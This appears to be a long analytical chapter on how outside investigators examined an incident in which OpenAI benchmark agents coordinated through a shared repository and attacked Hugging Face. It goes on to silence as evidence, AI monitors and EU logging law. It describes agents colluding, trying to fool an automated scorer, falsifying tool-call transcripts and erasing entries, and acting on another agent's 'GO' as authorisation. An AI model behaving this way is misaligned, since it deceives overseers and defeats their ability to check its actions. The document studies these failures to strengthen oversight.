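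OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving each other messages in a shared software repository, and within hours they had worked out how to compute any flag. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so they began trying to fool it. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. By 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

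### What the investigators had

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

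The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data and wait for OpenAI's staff to provide it.

During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. A search like that mostly finds agents whose part in the attack is already understood. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and on 3 August they asked for a broader set. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time and chose to go ahead with the existing data. In their second draft, the investigators reported that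 these transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the investigators' test, got a similar result and invited them back.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule, providing every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address, 1,196 in all. An outsider can judge what this rule would miss much more easily than what a list of suspicious signs would miss. The investigators' freedom to write publicly about gaps in their data probably helped them get the better set, since OpenAI invited them back to fill a gap they had described.

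### Tracing 100 messages

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators traced messages from the board back to them, much as the refund auditor traces payments back to the log. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the point at which an agent wrote each one. Their appendix gives these counts:

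| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message appeared | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a machine reset had wiped that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message | 1 |
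| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the figures Wijk and colleagues give in their text (93, six and one) add up to 100. They probably counted one message twice in the middle rows, which makes no practical difference.

The investigators conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. Because many transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the dataset captures a bit over 90% of that activity. Both figures are best estimates from a modest sample. By the 95% convention used earlier for refunds, one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as 95%, and seven misses in 100 are compatible with a true share as low as 87%.

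The result is more convincing because an earlier dataset had failed the same test. When the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, they sampled 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and found the writers of three. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then traced 25% of a larger sample of about 300. The test therefore gives very different answers for a poor dataset and a good one. The three extra matches also suggest that the AI tracer tended to overlook matches, which would make a dataset look less complete than it was. (A tracer that invented matches would have the opposite effect.)

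The test covers only the main board, but agents also communicated elsewhere in the repository and on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the repository, and the investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records.

OpenAI also supplied both records, and it made its copy of the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster that ran the repository, so they could have altered or deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try this earlier and fail, but they had no transcripts from that final week.

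Hugging Face's logs could provide a stricter test, because OpenAI did not write or collect them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions by the attackers. Comparing these actions with the transcripts could expose an attack that an agent had hidden behind a harmless-looking command. Investigators would still need to be somewhat cautious with these logs, since the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems too.

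### False entries in the transcripts

The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had managed to falsify transcripts. An earlier AI search for deception had missed this. A new search found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, with tool calls whose command or result had been falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then remarks in its reasoning that the trick worked.

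Every case they found was a small and obvious test like this one. That is only partly reassuring, because a search might find only obvious falsifications even if subtle ones existed. Wijk and colleagues argue that these tests are far from a falsification that leaves no trace, and that they would expect to see some attempts of middling quality if agents had got that far. The agents also had to take preparatory steps that were visible in their transcripts. These arguments make extensive falsification unlikely, but the search was unreliable and missed, for instance, falsified calls by the agent that founded the message board. The investigators expect the true share to be somewhat above 7% and do not rule out subtler cases.

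Agents also tried to erase earlier entries from their transcripts to hide from the scorer how they had obtained their flags. The investigators found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but they could not say the same of the following week, when the agents broke further into OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But the attestation covers only what OpenAI did to the files. It could be true even if OpenAI's agents had altered the transcripts before OpenAI handed them over.

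The agents' written reasoning helped to make up for the partly false logs. A search for agents planning to falsify their reasoning found none, and agents often wrote in it what they were faking and why. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it. Future investigators may not have this help, particularly with models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

### Reading the logs with one of the attackers' models

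Many of the transcripts run to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if they averaged one million, a person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

Twelve searches covered all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert a human. The estimate of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. For each relevant passage, the model wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read a selection and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only part of this analysis, and for three of the searches they had little time to read the final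 version.

The investigators caught several errors in the AI agents' work, some late. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The AI agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The AI agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the submission sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

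GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, making up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale, described earlier, a tool that shares its model with the system under examination scores 0 for technology. Critics have asked why the investigators did not use another company's model. The report does not make clear whether OpenAI would have allowed that. OpenAI might well have refused to send an unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor, but running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem.

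Wijk and colleagues still judged the AI agents necessary, because people alone could not have covered the material in the time available. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They are also less sure of their account of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

The investigators were best protected from errors where they could test the AI's work against known answers. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of those known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied correct times for 20 actions, which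 broadly matched the estimates. An overseer can trust a timeline built this way more than an AI agent's account of another agent's motives, which the investigators could not check against known answers.

### Which conclusions hold up

| Standing | Conclusion or question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate exchanged tens of thousands of messages and ran joint projects | The board and the transcripts agree, message by message |
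| Well supported | Some agents falsified tool calls | Visible in the transcripts and described in the agents' reasoning |
| Supported, but mostly through AI readers | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn about the scorer | AI searches, with people checking selected passages |
| Rests on trust | OpenAI removed nothing from the transcripts | OpenAI's attestation |
| Rests on trust | OpenAI never intended to release the main model | OpenAI's statement |
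| Open | Did any agent falsify its transcript more subtly? | No clear case found, but the searches missed some known falsification |
| Open | Did a few agents make serious efforts to deceive people? | Only weak examples found, and a search could easily miss rare ones |
| Open | What in training caused this, and would the agents have gone further? | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators' most valuable finding is probably about the agents' motive. According to early accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers. The investigators found that the agents could already compute the answers and were trying to find out how the scorer would judge them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but also describes agents that continued the attack because of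 the scorer, days after finding their flags.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI calls the investigation independent, but some critics reject that label. Their first complaint is about the dates it covered. OpenAI's own timeline of the incident runs for 69 days, from the first message board entry on 12 May to the takeover of an OpenAI cluster on 19 July. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts come from the last seven days of that period. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

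The questions were also narrow. The two sides agreed on seven, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed what they did. OpenAI asked for the one on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that outsiders don't know enough about what happened inside OpenAI before and after the attack, and may never know.

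OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than a hundred. It commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. Critics add that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident.

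The investigators acknowledge some of this pressure. They write that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the credits, and OpenAI extended the original two days to six and supplied more data than it had first offered. The investigators also state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

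OpenAI said it began the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the repository that day, and ended it on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support the end date, but the investigators did not check the start date. OpenAI said it redacted material to protect intellectual property. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the excluded weeks, but the investigators did not see the report before it was published or verify it.

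I think the critics are right about the report's scope but less persuasive when they dismiss its findings. A company trying to hide what its agents did would hardly have helped outsiders show that 1,200 of them had organised without its knowledge. The outside report is also fuller than OpenAI's on some points. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues do not reproduce the prompt either, but they explain that it told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it can't be used to judge how OpenAI handled the rest of the incident.

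### METR's proposals and later investigations

METR published its proposals for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. An investigation should establish what the agents did and why, which training conditions produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

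| What METR proposed | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, used for analysis, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since training was out of scope |
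| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |

Investigators would need most of the missing items to find a cause. A transcript can contain an agent's stated reason for joining an attack, but researchers would have to study the agent's training, or change it and compare the results, to learn which part made the agent willing. Similarly, the retailer would need a working copy of its refund agent, as well as the log, to find out why the agent skipped approvals.

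METR's Chris Painter discussed the attack, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents at a US Senate hearing on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also began to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

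METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research, shows how much redaction can vary. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which conclusions rest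 on hidden evidence, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

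## When can silence be taken as agreement or as good news?

OpenAI uses AI monitors to read its agents' reasoning, but the monitors were not running on the evaluations during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. The lack of alerts was therefore no sign that all was well.

Overseers may treat silence as evidence that probably nothing went wrong, since nobody raised an alarm, or as permission for the agent to act, since nobody objected. Suppose the refund agent messages Ortiz about an $840 refund and she doesn't answer. Colleagues who know her may be fairly sure that she doesn't mind, and they may be right, but the policy requires her approval and she hasn't given it.

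| Silence | As evidence that nothing is wrong | As permission |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor raises no alert | Only if it was running and would probably have caught the problem | None |
| A log has no entry | Depends on how reliably the software logs such events | None |
| A person does not stop an agent | Only if she was watching and understood what she saw | Only if she knew that her silence would count and had the power to stop it |
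| An AI reviewer does not object | Depends on whether it saw the action and how many bad ones it flags | Only within limits that someone with authority has set |
| A regulator lets a deadline pass | Weak if its staff may not have read the filing | Only if the law gives the deadline that effect |

### Would anyone have spoken up?

Silence is good evidence only if a problem would have broken it. For that to happen, someone must notice the problem, be able to report it, choose to do so, and reach the overseer. The chance of a report is the product of the four chances, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded:

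$$P(\text{report}\mid\text{problem})=P(\text{noticed})\times P(\text{able})\times P(\text{chose})\times P(\text{heard})$$

Suppose the retailer's auditor initially gives a 5% chance that the agent skipped approvals in the last week of March, and then hears no complaint from the managers. If the four chances are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, she would hear about a problem 48% of the time. Out of 1,000 such months, 50 have the problem, and in 26 of those she hears nothing. She also hears nothing in the 950 months without it (ignoring false alarms). So 26 of the 976 silent months have the problem, and her estimate falls from 5% to about 2.7%. Silence is about 1.9 times as likely without the problem as with it, which is its likelihood ratio.

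Improving the weakest step usually helps most. If the retailer protected staff who complain and so raised the third chance from 0.7 to 0.95, silence would lower the auditor's suspicion to 1.8%. If it perfected the last step instead, silence would lower that suspicion only to 2.5%. The dismissals at OpenAI described earlier could weaken this third step.

Silence from many people is weaker evidence that all is well than one might expect if their complaints can all be lost in the same way. If ten managers each had an independent 48% chance of alerting the auditor to a problem, the auditor would hear from none of them only 0.15% of the time. But suppose all their complaints go to one inbox, and there is a 5% chance that nobody reads it. Then about 5% of the time the auditor would hear nothing, even with a hundred managers.

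The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined an everyday form of this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). For instance, people dismiss a rumour of a coup because the news would have covered it. This is reasonable if some source would have found out and reported it, if the report has had time to spread, and if it would have reached them. The condition about time is easy to forget. If the retailer's managers first see the month's totals on 10 April, their silence on 31 March is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and their silence on 30 April is stronger evidence. In early September 2026, the Australian government did not yet know that an AI agent had accessed Medicare's non-public statistics, so an Australian would have been wrong to conclude from its silence that no agent had.

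The reasoning also fails when all of a person's sources leave out the same things, and the person may not be able to tell. An overseer who hears about an agent only from the team that runs it is in this position.

### The monitor that was not running

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running such monitors on many of its main training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI confirms in its account of the incident that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so the first of the four chances was zero for these monitors.

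OpenAI adds that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but for its review of the incident, OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitors of early July would have performed.

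According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using a shared software repository as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. When the repository failed a week later, the leaders of the incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The late-May warning seems to have failed at the last of the four steps. The 27 June alert reached people, but they let the run continue, so anyone further up the company who heard nothing was relying on their judgment as well as on the alarm.

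An overseer can reduce the first problem by asking for a regular message even when there is nothing to flag. The message should state how many runs were started, read and flagged, because a monitor that read all 12,000 runs and found nothing produces no alerts, and neither does one that read none of them. The count of runs started should come from the system that starts them, since a monitor cannot count runs that never reach it. The overseer also needs to plant some bad runs to see how many the monitor catches, for the same reason that the readers of altered logs needed testing.

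### A log without an entry

A missing entry can be bad news or good news. A refund with no entry in the approval system may never have been approved, while an agent's log that shows no unapproved refunds may mean there were none. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the event would have been recorded if it had happened. Zhao's rule for missing approvals applies this principle strictly by requiring the log to be complete for the relevant period.

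Suppose 20 of the 2,000 large refunds were unapproved. If the approval system loses one approval in 1,000, about two of the 1,980 approved refunds will have no entry. An auditor who finds a refund without an entry can be 91% sure that nobody approved it. But if managers give a tenth of their approvals by phone, 198 approved refunds will have no entry, and the auditor can be only 9% sure.

Silence in a log is even less reassuring when the agent can change that log. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls that replaced the command an agent had run with a different one, so a search of those transcripts for the real command could find nothing.

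### Reply only if you disagree

Auditors have rules for interpreting silence because they often ask outsiders to confirm a company's figures. A *positive* confirmation request asks a bank's customer, for example, to say whether she agrees with the stated balance. A *negative* request asks her to reply only if she disagrees. Negative requests are cheap, and most people never answer them.

XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505* (2011), New Zealand's text of the international standard on confirmations, explains why a customer's silence is weak evidence when an auditor has asked her to reply only if she disagrees with a figure. Her silence does not show that she received the request or checked the figure. She is also more likely to reply if the error is against her. A depositor may complain if the bank has understated her balance but keep quiet if it has overstated it. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA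 audit* notes that auditors often use these "negative" requests to look for understated retail deposits, which customers have a reason to complain about.

The retailer's customers would be a poor source of confirmation for the same reason. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused will probably write in, but one who received $840 without a manager's approval has no reason to complain and no way of knowing that anything went wrong.

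Under the international standard, an auditor may use negative requests as her only direct test for errors in the figures if four conditions all hold:

1. She has assessed the risk of error as low and has good evidence that the company's controls work.
2. The items are numerous, small and alike.
3. She expects very few exceptions.
4. She knows of no reason why people would ignore the request.

The American rule is stricter. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), from the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, states that negative requests alone never provide enough evidence. They may supplement other direct tests, for example in situations much like the first three conditions. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the amount of evidence from negative requests as "relatively insignificant". The standard applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

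If the auditor asks managers about individual refunds, the retailer fails even the more lenient test. The refunds are large, nobody has shown that the approval step works, and managers who were too busy to answer the agent may ignore the auditor too. She would do better with positive requests. Suppose, for example, that half of the managers ignore every request, and a fifth of those who open one agree without checking.

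| What the auditor receives | Probability if the manager approved the refund | Probability if she did not | Likelihood ratio for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply to a negative request | 100% | 60% | 1.7 |
| "I approved it", in reply to a positive request | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| No reply to a positive request | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Positive requests, which ask for a reply whether or not the recipient agrees, give better evidence from those who answer and identify those who don't. The PCAOB requires the auditor to follow up with anyone who doesn't reply and, if there is still no written reply, to test the item another way. An oral "yes" counts as no response. To catch recipients who agree without checking, the auditor can leave the amount blank and ask them to fill it in, although fewer people answer these requests.

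Both standards also require the auditor to control the exchange. If the retailer collects the replies, it could discard a manager's objection, and the auditor would think the manager had not replied.

### When silence is bad news

In the cases so far, the silent party would have spoken up about a problem. But a company with good news usually wants to announce it, so its silence may suggest that it has none. Sanford Grossman developed this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). It assumes that the company knows its product's quality, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but cannot lie.

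Suppose five vendors sell refund agents that skip approval on 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of large refunds. If all five stay silent, buyers will assume that each has the average rate, 2%. The vendor with 0% then gains by publishing its figure. The average of the other four is 2.5%, so the vendor with 1% now gains by publishing too. The vendors with 2% and 3% then publish in turn for the same reason. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers can work out its figure from its silence.

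Ronald Dye's reply, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), was that a silent party may have nothing to disclose. If outsiders cannot tell ignorance from concealment, the chain of disclosures stops partway. Suppose vendors' true scores on an approval test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a share *q* of vendors have taken the test, and nobody can prove that they haven't. Vendors publish scores above some cut-off *v* and hide the rest. Buyers treat a silent vendor as average for the silent group, so *v* must equal that average:

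$$v=\frac{(1-q)\cdot 50+q\cdot\frac{v}{100}\cdot\frac{v}{2}}{(1-q)+q\cdot\frac{v}{100}}$$

The untested vendors average 50, and those that hide a score average *v*/2. Solving for *v* gives:

| Vendors that have taken the test | Score buyers assume from silence | Silent vendors that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

If every vendor has taken the test, the assumed score falls to zero, which is the 1981 result. A buyer can therefore learn more from silence by first finding out whether the vendor has the information. Requiring every vendor to run the test would make silence much more damaging, even if none had to publish.

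There are other innocent reasons for silence, such as customers' privacy, security or a lawyer's advice. In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's logs by late September. If both had the logs and were free to publish them, each would have had a reason to release logs that supported its account. Each side's silence would then count against its own account, so an outsider can learn little from the two together.

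The argument only partly applies to an AI agent's report. In the file reviews described earlier, agents often left files unread without mentioning it, possibly because they hadn't noticed, and Dye's reply covers that case. An overseer can remove the ambiguity by requiring an answer on each point. If the form includes the question "How many refunds went out without approval?", the agent has to give a number or leave a visible blank.

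### When silence gives permission

The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), describes a chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and Simmons counts the members' silence as consent. He argues that silence can count as consent only if people know that their consent is at issue, have a reasonable period with a clear end in which to object, and have an easy way to do so. Objecting also must not harm them too much.

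Suppose the refund agent writes in the managers' chat, "I will refund $900 on order 5512 at 3 p.m. unless someone objects." A manager's silence counts as permission only if she saw the message, knew that silence would count, and had both time to check the order and a simple way to refuse. She must also have the authority to approve the refund. Silence from warehouse staff in the same chat adds nothing, because they don't have that authority.

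Philosophers disagree about how far silence suggests agreement. Sanford Goldberg argues in *Conversational Pressure* (2020) that people in a cooperative conversation are entitled by default to expect anyone who rejects a statement to say so. Jennifer Lackey is more sceptical in *Silence and Objecting* (2018), because people also keep quiet when they lack power or fear the consequences. Philip Pettit, writing about free speech in *Enfranchising Silence* (1994), similarly argues that silence can express approval only where people are free to object. Lackey's caution seems the better guide for AI agents, because an agent may post hundreds of messages a day and staff generally don't feel they owe each one an answer, though they might feel that with a colleague's messages.

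Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face treated other agents as able to authorise their actions. OpenAI reports that one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the others to consent or veto, and one vetoed it. Silence from the others would not have given the agent permission, because none of them had the authority to give it. OpenAI is now building training tasks to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

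The on-call staff on 27 June had the authority to stop the agents. When they let the evaluation continue, they knew about the message board and some scanning of the network, but the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away, so nobody could reasonably treat their decision as permission for the attack.

### Reviewers who do not object

OpenAI offers customers of its Codex coding agent an AI reviewer called auto-review. It examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either asks the user for confirmation or blocks the risky ones. OpenAI had not applied it to the July evaluations. The company later ran it on a set of transcripts from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

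A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions may be able to detect an attack, but any single action it doesn't flag could still be dangerous. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of flagging each dangerous action, independently of the others. In an attack with 20 dangerous steps, it will almost certainly flag at least one, but it also has an 88% chance of missing at least one. A reviewer's silence is also no evidence about actions it never sees, such as a refund that the agent has split to stay under the $500 threshold.

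The retailer could legitimately delegate approval of some refunds to an AI reviewer, but it could no longer report that a person approved those refunds.

Human reviewers can be just as silent. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that some of them had switched from approving each step to watching and interrupting, which is a reasonable way to supervise if they are in fact watching.

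The retailer could find out by planting refunds that a manager ought to reject and counting how many she approves. If she approves nearly all of them, her clicks are little better than silence as evidence, though they do at least show that the request reached her screen. (A click that only the agent's interface has logged is weaker still, as the email case showed.)

### Approval by default

Some laws treat a regulator's inaction as approval. Under the EU's merger regulation, a merger counts as cleared if the European Commission misses its deadline for a decision. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. These rules satisfy several of Simmons's conditions: the regulator knows what its silence will mean, the deadline is clear, and it can object without much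 harm to itself.

Other deadlines allow a plan to go ahead when they expire, without showing that the regulator found it harmless or even finished reviewing it. American companies planning a large merger, for example, must notify the competition authorities and wait, usually for 30 days. If the period ends without a request for more information, they may merge, but the authorities can still sue them afterwards. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, facing a surge of filings, began sending some companies letters warning that its investigation was still open and that they would merge at their own risk.

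Approval by default has real advantages where stakes are low and objecting is easy. It stops a busy official from blocking harmless work by doing nothing, and it saves people's attention for the cases that need it. The retailer can compare the costs. Let *r* be the share of requests that are wrong and *L* the loss from granting one. Managers catch a share *a* of wrong requests if they must approve each one and a smaller share *b* if they need only object. If each approval costs *k* in a manager's time, approval by default is cheaper when

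$$r\,L\,(a-b)<k$$

Suppose 1% of requests for a $40 refund are wrong, and managers would catch 90% of the wrong ones if they had to approve every request but 30% if silence counted as approval. Treating silence as approval would add 24 cents in errors per refund, which is less than the $1 an approval costs, so the retailer should accept silence. Now suppose the refund is $840, 3% of requests are wrong, and an approval costs $10. At the same catch rates, the extra errors would cost about $15 per refund, so the retailer should require an answer. This comparison assumes that the loss is limited and mostly financial. It does not apply to actions that could cause serious, irreversible harm.

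It also depends on managers keeping up. At five minutes a request, a manager can read twelve an hour. If the agent sends her sixty in that time, at least four in five will go through unread, and anyone who wants to get a bad refund through can wait for a busy hour. The retailer could limit how many requests each manager receives and hold the rest until she has time.

After the attack, OpenAI chose the opposite default for its most serious alerts. According to OpenAI's technical report, when the monitoring system pages staff, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company was also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responded. The retailer could apply the same principle with the safeguard proposed earlier, a payment processor that refuses unapproved refunds. An unanswered request would then delay a customer's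 refund, and the customer would have reason to complain.

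## What do current laws require developers to record and let others check?

OpenAI wrote its own 30-minute rule and can change it. A law can make such rules compulsory and punish companies that ignore them. But as of December 2026, the European Union's detailed rules on AI logs are at least a year from taking effect, and the main American state laws apply only to companies that build the most advanced models.

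### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I covers products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The act distinguishes a system's *provider*, who develops it, from its *deployer*, who uses it. In the refund case, the agent's developer is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

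| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it; deployer assigns people | Overseers can understand the system's limits and have the training and authority to act |
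| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Provider | A report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |

The Annex III duties were due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties in the first three rows to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late.

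The starting date for incident reports is less clear. An online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone that article. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. The bank is probably right in practice, since only providers of high-risk systems must report, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until those dates.

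If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change is debatable. It probably should, because the completeness of SWE-agent's records depended heavily on the model it was running.

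Human oversight is the hardest of the four duties to prove. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence. A chart shows who is responsible for an agent, but not whether that person ever intervened. The IAPP wants to see a named reviewer, the events that require the reviewer to step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

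### What the authorities can demand

According to the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, national authorities supervise most high-risk systems and can obtain their logs. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally takes over supervision when the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. If the retailer bought its agent from OpenAI and the agent ran on an OpenAI model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, and a national authority would supervise the retailer.

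The European Union's amendment lets the AI Office inspect the providers it supervises. It can enter their premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, require explanations of their systems, and appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover, whereas many of the evaluators described earlier had access only because a company invited them.

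The AI Office can ask a provider for information by simple request or by formal decision. The provider may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A request by formal decision is binding. A simple request must include a warning about fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and the warning in a binding request also covers incomplete answers. An overseer worried about omissions should therefore prefer a binding request, even though the article on fines covers incomplete replies to both kinds.

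The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a false or incomplete answer, it is €7.5 million or 1%. If a large company lied to hide a violation and the AI Office imposed both maximum fines, the lie would raise the total by a third, from 3% to 4% of turnover. That increase would do little to deter a company that expects the lie to work.

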